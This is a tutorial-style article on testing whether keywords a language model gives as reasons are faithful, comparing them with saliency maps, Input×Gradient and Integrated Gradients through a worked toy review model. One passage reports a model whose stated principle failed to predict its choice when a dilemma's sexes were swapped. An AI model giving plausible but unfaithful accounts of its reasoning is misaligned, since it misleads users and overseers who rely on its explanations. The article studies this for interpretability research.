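# Saliency maps, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP as comparison methods for testing keyword explanations

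## What it means for keywords to be faithful to a decision

A keyword explanation gives a few words from a text as the reason for a model's decision about it. Suppose a language model classifies the film review "superb, moving, not dull but slow" as positive and, when a user asks why, names the words *superb* and *moving*. The answer looks sensible, but the decision may have depended on *not dull*, or on some mixture of words that no short list captures. To check, researchers compare the list with lists computed from the model itself, most often using four attribution methods: saliency maps, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP. Attribution methods give each input word a number for its part in the model's output.

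Models often give keywords as reasons for a decision without being asked. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an exchange in which a user asked ChatGPT whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was positive. ChatGPT answered that it seemed to be, and added that the phrases "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth" suggested admiration. The first two phrases are praise, but the third is the name of the story's setting, and a reader cannot tell from the answer whether it affected the decision.

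### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its decision, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two, which they considered dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least have made the judge cautious.

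*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), gives two extreme cases that show how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If readers were asked which words they would base the decision on, and were then given their own answer as the model's reason, they would find it entirely plausible, even though it had nothing to do with the model. An implausible list is also hard to interpret. If the list for a sentiment classifier consists of *the* and *a*, the list may be wrong, or the model may really have learned an accidental pattern in its training data.

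Keywords that a model lists to explain its own decision may well be unfaithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate record of how it reached the answer. Its training also rewards coherent, helpful text, which favors plausible explanations. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that the words a model picks out are its "guess" at an explanation, drawn from training data.

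That conclusion is probably too strong as a general rule. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) judged explanations by whether they help to predict the model's answers. They gave a second model a question (for instance, whether a certain patient has heart disease) and the first model's answer, then had it predict the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models of the 2025 generation and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap to perfect prediction. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer, which should not happen if the explanations were pure guesswork.

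The same experiment also found the kind of failure that worried Jacovi and Goldberg. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, though anyone who had read the first explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again. These explanations were written in full sentences, but a list of keywords can mislead in the same way, and it gives readers less text from which to detect the problem.

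### Where the keywords come from

The term *extracted keywords* covers any words taken from the input and offered as the reason for a decision, whoever or whatever picked them.

Often the model itself picks the keywords, which makes them a self-explanation, an explanation the model writes of its own decision. In an example from *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025), the model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative, is asked for the most important word, and replies "hate". In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked for as many phrases as human annotators had marked in the same text. Huang and colleagues tried asking for keywords both before and after the decision. The order matters because keywords that come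 first are part of the text from which the model decides, so they may influence the decision they are meant to explain.

A separate extractor can also pick the keywords. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The first reads the whole text and selects some words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. Training penalises wrong predictions and long or scattered selections, but uses no labels for which words are correct. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Dai and Goebel (2026) use the same approach in *Learn from A Rationalist*. They replace every unselected word with zeros, aim to keep about a tenth of a film review, and regard the result as faithful by design.

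The guarantee covers only the second network, which cannot use a word it never received. The first network read the whole text, and its choice of keywords may depend on words it left out. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherent interpretability" as a claim that needs the same tests as any other explanation, and that seems right here. The guarantee also does not apply to an ordinary language model, which reads the whole text and decides in one go.

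Human annotators are the remaining source. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven existing datasets into a benchmark containing texts in which people marked the passages that support the correct label. The annotators agreed well on film reviews, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1). Such marks are good evidence of what people find relevant. DeYoung and colleagues note that a match with them suggests an explanation is plausible but does not show whether the model relied on those words.

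### Why there is no answer key

For ordinary models, there is no set of texts labelled with the truly faithful keywords against which to check each list. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply one, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need the explanation. Labels from annotators do not help either, because annotators mark the reasons for the right answer, while a faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

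That leaves the model's behaviour, which is usually tested by deleting the listed words, or keeping only those words, and recording what happens to the output. The result means little without a comparison, as figures from Doi and colleagues show. They wanted to train models on faithful explanations but had none, so they computed substitutes by replacing each word in turn with a redaction mark and choosing the word whose loss most reduced the probability of the model's answer. On 1,000 short messages, masking the word that a 7-billion-parameter model had itself named changed the decision in 12.4 percent of cases, while masking the computed word changed it in 34.2 percent. The model's own choices were clearly worse than what was attainable, but not as poor as 12.4 percent alone suggests, since many messages contain no single word that determines the decision.

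This is why computed lists are useful as a comparison. They show roughly what score is achievable for a given model and text, and a random list shows what score to expect by chance. The comparison also suits the graded notion of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, which asks how faithful a list is instead of labeling it faithful or unfaithful.

A computed list can also misrepresent the model, so if it disagrees with the model's keywords, either may be wrong. The experiment by Doi and colleagues favored the substitutes, because nearly the same operation selected the words and scored them. Dai and Goebel object more broadly that attribution methods applied after the fact do not ensure faithful explanations. The methods also rest on different assumptions about what it means for a word to be absent, or what the text should be compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive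 Feature Attribution*, conclude that no method is free of such assumptions.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

The literature uses the word "baseline" for two unrelated things. In *MASE* (2025), which proposes a new attribution method, the "baseline algorithms" are the methods compared with the new one, including SHAP, a gradient method and a random ordering of the words. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), the "baseline input" is the neutral input from which Integrated Gradients starts, such as one in which every word has the same average representation. "The Integrated Gradients baseline" could therefore mean either the keywords that Integrated Gradients produces for comparison or the neutral input it starts from.

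A *comparison method* produces a keyword list that researchers score alongside the list being tested. A *reference input* is the empty or neutral input from which an attribution method measures change.

### What the four methods work with

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and does all later computation on these vectors. It outputs a score for each possible class or next token. An attribution method explains one of these scores, called the target score. The target score may be the probability of the chosen class or its logit, the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

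For each number in a word's embedding, the gradient gives the rate at which the target score would rise or fall if that number changed by a tiny amount. Gradient methods for text use embeddings because their numbers can change by any amount, however small, while words cannot.

The simplest saliency map scores each word by the size of the gradient at its embedding. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so a word can count for or against the decision. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over many steps from the reference input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. KernelSHAP, which uses no gradients, masks many subsets of the words, records the target score for each subset, and fits the word weights that best account for those scores.

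Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, which ChatGPT's owner did not provide when Huang and colleagues studied the model. They had to compare ChatGPT's keywords with methods that only remove words and look at the output. KernelSHAP also needs only this kind of access.

### A model small enough to check by hand

The review "superb, moving, not dull but slow" is an invention, and so is the following model that scores it. Each word is a single number, 1 if the word is present and 0 if a mask hides it: *s* for superb, *m* for moving, *n* for not, *d* for dull and *l* for slow. The model ignores "but". Its target score is

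f = 0.6(s + m − s·m) + 0.4·n²·d − 0.2·l

and its decision is "positive" whenever f is above 0.3. The full review scores 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.8. The empty review, with all five words masked, scores 0 and is the natural reference input.

*Superb* and *moving* are redundant evidence. Either one brings in 0.6, and the two together bring in no more than that. Mask one of them and the score stays at 0.8; mask both and it drops to 0.2, which is no longer positive. *Not* and *dull* count only as a pair. Together they add 0.4, and if either is missing the whole 0.4 goes with it. *Slow* counts against the review, which would score 1.0 without it. (The score is therefore not a probability: *slow* alone gives −0.2.)

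Raising *l* from 1 to 1.01 lowers the score by 0.002, so the gradient for *slow* is −0.2. The square on *n* has no effect on the score when each word is either fully present or fully masked, because 1² is 1 and 0² is 0. But it does change the gradient, so *not* and *dull* have different slopes even though neither word contributes to the score without the other.

The answer "superb and moving" is faithful to the extent that it names words on which the decision depends, since masking both overturns it. But it omits "not dull", which scores 0.4 with everything else masked, enough for a positive decision. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that explanations which score the parts of an input rest on the assumption that the parts contribute independently. That assumption fails in this model for both the redundant pair and the pair that works only together.

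As a result, even someone who can read the formula cannot say outright how much credit *superb* deserves. One could argue for 0, because removing the word changes nothing, for 0.6, because the word adds that much on its own, or for 0.3, as its half of a shared contribution. The attribution methods assign credit by different rules, and their values for this review differ.

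## Computing saliency maps and Input×Gradient on text

Saliency maps and Input×Gradient are the simplest of the four methods because both use only the gradient of the target score at the original input text.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed saliency maps for image classifiers. They started from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient therefore changes the score a lot.

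Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied the idea to film reviews. They treated each word as a switch set to 1 and took the derivative with respect to the switch, which measures the effect of turning the word down slightly. This derivative equals the gradient at the word's embedding multiplied by the embedding, which is Input×Gradient. They called its absolute value saliency. They scored whole sentences in the same way and kept the top fifth of each review. A separate classifier labeled these extracts correctly 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.0 percent for full reviews and 73.2 percent for randomly chosen sentences. The selected sentences clearly carried the sentiment, but a second classifier's success cannot show that the first model relied on them.

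### What the two numbers mean

Suppose a word has embedding **e** and the gradient of the target score there is **g**, a vector of the same length. Then

saliency = |**g**|

Input×Gradient = **e**·**g** = e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …

where |**g**| is the length of the gradient vector. Researchers also reduce the vector to one number in other ways, which can change the ranking of the words.

Saliency measures how fast the score changes when a word's embedding moves a tiny distance in the direction that changes the score most. This sensitivity is different from how much the word contributed to the score. Covert and Lee (2022) note in their lecture slides, *Propagation-based explanations*, that sensitivity to a feature need not be related to the effect of removing it.

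Input×Gradient comes closer to estimating the effect of removing a word. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent line. If the score kept changing at its present rate while the embedding shrank to zero, the score would fall by **e**·**g**. A positive value therefore means the word supports the decision, and a negative value means the word counts against it. The estimate is guaranteed to be exact only if the model is linear.

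The estimate also depends on what an input of zero represents. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function of handwritten digits, one with pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradients are identical, but Input×Gradient gives different maps. In a language model, an embedding of all zeros usually corresponds to no word, so Input×Gradient estimates the effect of a change that no edit to the text could produce. Some researchers measure changes from a more natural starting point. For example, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) uses the embedding of a blank space for its own method.

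A method's name does not always match its formula. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) multiplies gradients by inputs to get one score per word for every method it tests, including the one it calls vanilla gradient. Readers should check which formula produced the "saliency" scores in a results table.

### The steps for a text

1. The software splits the text into tokens and looks up the embedding of each.
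2. In a forward pass, the model computes its output from these embeddings, and the researcher picks out one number as the target score.
3. In a backward pass, the software applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the embeddings. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to find out how to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed.
4. Each token now has its own gradient vector. With 50 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, that makes 204,800 derivatives. Saliency takes the length of each vector, and Input×Gradient multiplies each vector by the token's embedding and adds up the products.

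A classifier has one score per class, but a chat model answers in words, so the target is usually the score of an output token such as "positive". When a word consists of several tokens, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which compares attributions with the brain activity of people listening to stories, uses the score of the first token.

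The backward pass also computes gradients for text outside the passage being explained, such as the instructions and the words the model has already written. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much attribution such text receives, using Integrated Gradients on 120 short questions. The question received 25 percent of the total attribution, the model's own earlier output 29 percent, and the system prompt and formatting tokens the remaining 46 percent. A fair comparison with keywords from a review therefore has to rank only the words of the review.

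### The film review worked through

For the invented review "superb, moving, not dull but slow", the target score is

f = 0.6(s + m − s·m) + 0.4·n²·d − 0.2·l

and every word that counts has the value 1. The derivatives are:

- superb: 0.6(1 − m) = 0
- moving: 0.6(1 − s) = 0
- not: 0.8·n·d = 0.8
- dull: 0.4·n² = 0.4
- slow: −0.2

Each input equals 1, so multiplying the gradient by it changes nothing, and the two methods differ only in the sign for *slow*. The last column shows how much the score actually falls when a mask hides only that word.

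| Word | Saliency | Input×Gradient | Fall in score when masked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| moving | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| dull | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| slow | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Both methods rank *not* and *dull* highest, so their top two words would not overlap with a model's explanation that named *superb* and *moving*. But masking *superb* and *moving* changes the decision, while masking *not* and *dull* leaves it positive, with a score of 0.4. In this case, the gradient methods, rather than the explanation, fail to identify the words the decision depends on.

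The saliency map also ranks *slow* third, ahead of both words of praise, without showing that it is the only word that counts against the review. Input×Gradient shows this through the sign of each word's score. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) used these signs to study a model that classifies cancer pathology reports. The signs showed which words supported the predicted type of cancer and which opposed it, and the study identified conflicting evidence as one source of the model's errors.

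The Input×Gradient scores add up to 1.0, while the model's score rises by 0.8 from the empty review to the full one. The gap is small only because two larger errors partly cancel. *Superb* and *moving* receive no credit, although together they raise the model's score by 0.6. *Not* and *dull* receive a combined 1.2, although together they raise it by only 0.4.

### Saturation

The zeros for *superb* and *moving* are an example of saturation, where the output has leveled off and its gradient is near zero even though the inputs matter. With *moving* present, slightly increasing or decreasing *superb* does not change the output. Input×Gradient correctly predicts that masking *superb* alone has no effect, but adding its scores for the two words wrongly predicts that masking both has no effect either.

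Multiplying by the input cannot fix this, because a zero gradient times any embedding is still zero. Bau Lab's course notes *Week 7* list Input×Gradient as a solution to saturation, but elsewhere correctly say that saturation still affects it. The averaging in Integrated Gradients is meant to address the problem.

Shrikumar and colleagues, who used Input×Gradient mainly to compare with their own method, give a similar example with two inputs. When both inputs move from 0 to −1, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but both gradients are zero there. They also trained a network to recognize DNA sequences containing two particular patterns. In the sequence they show, Input×Gradient missed one pattern, although the network needed both.

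Attention is a built-in source of saturation in language models. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, giving each position a weight, and the weights add up to one. Edin and colleagues describe two positions that carry the same information and have a weight of 0.5 each. If the model attends less to one, the other's weight rises by the same amount, and the output stays the same. They proved that the gradient at the attention scores, from which the model computes the weights, then nearly vanishes. They found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. However, a redundant word in a real model will seldom score exactly zero, because the gradient also reaches it by other routes, including through the information that attention copies from it.

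Saliency maps can be misleading on text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, computed saliency for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, the second clause had all the high scores and "I hate the movie" had almost no saliency. Yet the network classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified the second clause on its own as positive. The negative decision must have come from the first clause, despite its low scores. Li and colleagues suggested that derivatives approximate highly nonlinear models too roughly.

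### Products counted more than once

The score of 0.8 for *not* is twice the word's actual contribution. The factor n, which represents *not*, appears twice in the term 0.4·n²·d. Differentiation handles each occurrence separately while holding the other factors at their full values, so each occurrence adds the entire 0.4 to the score.

The same thing happens inside language models, where attention multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the text. Edin and colleagues give an example with an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, so the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the result by 180, but Input×Gradient gives 360. To fix this, they divide the gradient by two at each such multiplication.

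This overcounting seems to do more harm in practice than saturation in attention. Edin and colleagues combined corrections for both problems with a third correction, then removed one at a time. On five models and six datasets, they measured how far the model's output fell when the top-scoring words were deleted. Without the division by two, the result was worse in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. For the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on yes-or-no questions, the fall shrank from 0.59 to 0.09. Removing the correction for saturation in attention never changed the result by more than 0.13, and sometimes improved it.

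In the same study, plain Input×Gradient scored between 0.00 and 0.08 on five of the six datasets for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so deleting the words it ranked highest hardly changed the output. A model's own keywords could easily beat that, so doing so would be weak evidence that they are faithful. AttnLRP, a newer method, did better than Input×Gradient in 29 of the 30 cases where Edin and colleagues tested both. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), AttnLRP can run as Input×Gradient with changes to some of the nonlinear layers, including those that multiply. Researchers who already compute Input×Gradient on a large language model could therefore get a much stronger comparison with little extra work.

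### Noisy gradients

A gradient is the slope at a single point, and in a deep network the slope can change sharply over tiny distances. Suppose the film review model had an extra term, 0.01·sin(100·l). This term would change the score by at most 0.01, but it would move the gradient for *slow* from −0.2 to about 0.66, making the review's only criticism look like its second-strongest point in favor.

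Most of the evidence on noise comes from image classifiers. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) shows that gradients in plain networks look more and more like white noise as layers are added, at least before training. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged, greatly reduce the effect. Language models have skip connections, so their gradients are probably less noisy than those of plain networks of the same depth.

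*SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the noise in a saliency map by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients. It is less clear whether smoothing makes an explanation more faithful. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the noise in image networks to the layers that shrink the image. After this noise was filtered out, the gradients predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as before and scored higher on faithfulness tests. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that the noise reflects sharp transitions in the network's behavior, so a smoothed map explains a smoother network than the real one.

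Both can be right, because they concern changes of different sizes. The ripple in the example is a real property of the model, so a faithful account of tiny changes would include it. Keyword tests delete whole words, and the ripple is irrelevant to a change that large. Some smoothing is therefore easier to justify for keyword tests than for studies of small changes.

### Logit or probability

Softmax turns a classifier's logits into probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit as their target score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Using the logit is still common, but *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between logits and probabilities as unsettled.

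The main objection to using logits comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same quantity to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. But if that quantity depends on the input, adding it changes the gradient of each logit.

In the film review example, let *f* be the logit for "positive" and let the logit for "negative" be a constant 0.3. The decision rule is the same as before, and the probability of "positive" is 62 percent. Adding 2·l to both logits leaves the probability and decision for every possible review unchanged, but raises the gradient of the "positive" logit for *slow* from −0.2 to 1.8. This makes *slow* the top keyword for a positive verdict.

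Srinivas and Fleuret proved that this can happen, but not how much ordinary training distorts logit gradients. They note that these gradients usually look sensible, and suggest that the gradients reflect what typical inputs of a class look like. Their experiments on small images supported this idea. If it also holds for text, a word could score highly because it is typical of positive reviews, whether or not it affected the model's decision about this particular review.

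Probabilities have a different weakness. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that the gradient of a class's probability p is

∇p = p·(∇z − average of ∇z over all classes, weighted by their probabilities)

where z is the logit. A word that raises all logits equally gets zero, as it should. But when the model is nearly certain, the weighted average is almost the same as the gradient of the chosen class's logit, and the difference shrinks toward zero. With two classes, the shrinking factor is p(1 − p), or about 0.001 at a probability of 99.9 percent. Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities, but suggest logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients.

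This shrinkage does not change how the words of a single text are ranked, because it reduces every word's gradient by the same factor. For the same reason, saliency and Input×Gradient each give the same ranking whether the target is the probability, its logarithm or the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows, in work on tracing outputs to training data, that the gradient of the log-odds does not fade as the model becomes more certain. Adding the same quantity to every logit also leaves the log-odds unchanged, so they are the safest target for these two methods.

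The choice between logit and probability can change a keyword list considerably. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a language model and found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the word scores for the logit and those for the probability, where 1 would mean the same order. The top five tokens overlapped by only 54 percent on average.

### Cost and access

Both methods need one forward and one backward pass per target score, and Covert and Lee note that the amount of computation depends only weakly on the number of input features. Methods that alter the input and measure the change in output need hundreds of passes or more, according to Muzellec and colleagues. Dhaubhadel and colleagues chose Input×Gradient because of this difference. In earlier work they had used LIME, which repeatedly removes random words, and found that getting stable results on long pathology reports took a lot of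 computation. With Input×Gradient they could analyze about 13,000 reports.

The backward pass needs the model's weights, so outside researchers run it on open models such as Llama. Free software such as the Inseq library does the computation. An open model's gradients explain only that model's decision, so they can't replace a closed model's gradients, even when both models give the same answer.

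## Computing Integrated Gradients and choosing its reference input

Saliency maps and Input×Gradient give *superb* and *moving* no credit because both methods use only the gradient at the full review, which is zero for these words. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients at weaker versions of the review, where more praise would still have raised the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method and tried it on image, text and chemistry models.

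### The formula

The method draws a straight line from a reference input x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient along it. For each number xᵢ in the input,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

where α is the position on the line, 0 at the reference input and 1 at the real one. The exact average is an integral, hence the name. In a language model, each number in a word's embedding gets a score, and the word's score is their sum. With a reference of zero and only the gradient at α = 1, the formula reduces to Input×Gradient.

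For the film review, with the empty review as the reference, every word has the value α at position α.

- The gradient for *superb* is 0.6(1 − α). It falls from 0.6 to 0 along the line and averages 0.3. *Moving* gets the same.
- The gradient for *not* is 0.8α², which averages 0.267.
- The gradient for *dull* is 0.4α², which averages 0.133.
- The gradient for *slow* is −0.2 throughout.

The top two words are now *superb* and *moving*, and removing both overturns the decision. They split their 0.6 equally, while *not* and *dull* together get the 0.4 that they actually add. *Not* still gets twice as much as *dull* because of the square in the formula.

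### The steps, and a check on the result

1. Choose a target score and a reference input, and compute the target score for both the reference and the real text.
2. Choose a number of steps, N, and place N evenly spaced points on the line between the two inputs.
3. Run a forward and a backward pass at each point, and average the gradients.
4. Multiply the average by the difference between the real and reference embeddings, and add up the products for each word.
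5. Add up the scores of all the words. The sum should match the change in target score from the reference to the real text. If it does not, increase N.

The exact scores for the review add up to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.267 + 0.133 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is the full change in score. A computer can only approximate the average. With four steps, at the midpoints of four equal segments of the line (α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875), *not* gets 0.2625 and *dull* gets 0.131. The sum is 0.794, which is 0.8 percent too low. One step gives a sum of 0.7, a gap of 12.5 percent, and two steps give 0.775, a gap of 3.1 percent. Sundararajan and colleagues accept a gap of up to 5 percent, so one step is not enough here.

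A small gap does not guarantee that the individual scores are right, because errors in different words can cancel. The summation formula that Sundararajan and colleagues published takes the gradient at the end of each stretch instead of the middle, and on this review it goes wrong in just this way:

| Word | Exact | Four midpoints | Four endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
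| moving | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| not | 0.267 | 0.2625 | 0.375 |
| dull | 0.133 | 0.131 | 0.1875 |
| slow | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.794 | 0.8125 |

With four endpoints the sum is off by only 1.6 percent, yet *not* ranks first by a wide margin. With 20 endpoints the error is below 0.1 percent and *not* still leads narrowly, at 0.287 against 0.285. For a keyword list, it therefore also makes sense to double the number of steps and see whether the top words stay the same.

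The choice of target score matters more for Integrated Gradients than for the simpler gradient methods. Integrated Gradients may rank words differently for a probability than for its log-odds, because the factor relating the two gradients, p(1 − p), changes along the line from the reference input to the actual input.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which attribution method is best, since a poor result may be the fault of the model, the altered inputs or the method. They started instead from axioms, properties that they thought every method should have. Three of them matter most:

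- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the target score of the input minus that of the reference input. The check in step 5 relies on this.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the reference differ in one feature only, and their target scores differ, that feature gets a score other than zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every possible input also get the same attributions, however differently their builders wired them.

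Saturation makes plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom. Suppose an output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from the reference input, x = 0. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, the whole change in the output. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid the flat region by passing finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients. But the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so these methods can give the same input different scores in two networks that compute the same function.

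Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that the axioms single out their method. They argued that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the reference to the input, satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two further axioms. They also argued that the straight line is the only single route that gives equal scores to two input features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values.

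Neither part holds as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, traced the first part to an economics theorem about sharing the cost of a project. The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's score can fall as well as rise. Routes that double back also satisfy the axioms, and they can give negative credit even when no input ever lowers the score. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, challenged the second part by constructing a route that is straight when the two inputs have matching values and curved otherwise. They admitted that it was artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a less artificial route that adapts to the model, and includes a proof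 that it treats interchangeable inputs equally.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the uniqueness claim holds under several other sets of axioms. One set applies only to routes that never double back, and requires both equal treatment and scores that do not depend on the units in which an input is measured.

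These proofs support using Integrated Gradients for keyword tests less strongly than they seem to. They all take the reference input as given, so they don't help in choosing one. Shapley values, which agree with Integrated Gradients on some models, also satisfy the original axioms. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet every reasonable requirement at once.

### Choosing a reference input for text

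Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a reference input that has a target score near zero and carries no signal of its own. A black image does this fairly well for object recognition, but text has no obvious equivalent. Researchers mostly use one of four substitutes for each word:

- **The zero vector.** Sundararajan and colleagues recommended it because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so that zero is the limit of unimportance. They conceded that it is not a valid input to a text model.
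- **The padding token,** which fills up short texts to a common length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that its embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a real word.
- **The mask token.** Models such as BERT learn by filling in words hidden behind this token, so they have met it often as a sign that a word is missing.
- **The average embedding** of the whole vocabulary.

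A small change of reference can reorder a keyword list. Suppose a placeholder in the film review model leaves each word at 0.1 instead of 0, as it might if the placeholder's embedding slightly resembled every word's. *Superb* and *moving* then get 0.243 each and *not* gets 0.266, which puts *not* first. The scores still pass the check in step 5, because they add up to 0.706, the model's output for the full review minus its output for the new reference.

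Experiments differ on which substitute is best. Enguehard compared padding and mask tokens on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three sets of film reviews. The comparison used comprehensiveness, which is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when the top fifth of the words is removed. The mask token did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and it increased comprehensiveness from 0.186 to 0.534 on long reviews with DistilBERT. Input×Gradient, which has no reference input, scored almost the same in both sets of results, so a change in the scoring probably does not explain the improvement.

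*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* reports the opposite for a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. On tweets, film reviews and stories of verbal abuse, the mask token consistently gave the worst results, and the zero vector, padding token and average embedding were about equally good. The differences were small, however. The study used the zero vector, partly because its target score was closest to zero for most text lengths. Since both studies used RoBERTa, the best reference seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

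*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the reference input for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position. Most chat models are autoregressive. They learn to predict each token from the ones before it and have no mask token. The paper argues that autoregressive models have no comparable reference, because they never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information.

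Some evidence suggests that this causes problems in practice. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested a variant of Integrated Gradients with a zero reference on a language model. The variant assigned far too much influence to tokens early in the text, which obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". Gradients were very large near the reference, so the least natural inputs dominated the average. This is probably because language models rescale vectors to a standard size before processing them, which magnifies small changes to a vector close to zero. However, *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer large language and vision-language models, found Integrated Gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad.

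### Words that match the reference

Because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), any part of the input that equals the reference gets exactly zero credit, however much the model relies on it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a blackbird with a black image as the reference, so the bird's black pixels can get no credit. In text, if the reference is the average embedding, a word whose embedding is close to that average gets little credit.

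Keeping a word in the reference can also reduce the credit other words get. If the reference for the film review kept *superb* and masked the other four words, *superb* would get zero because it is the same in the reference and the review. *Moving* would also get zero because *superb* is present at every point on the line between them, and *moving* adds nothing to it.

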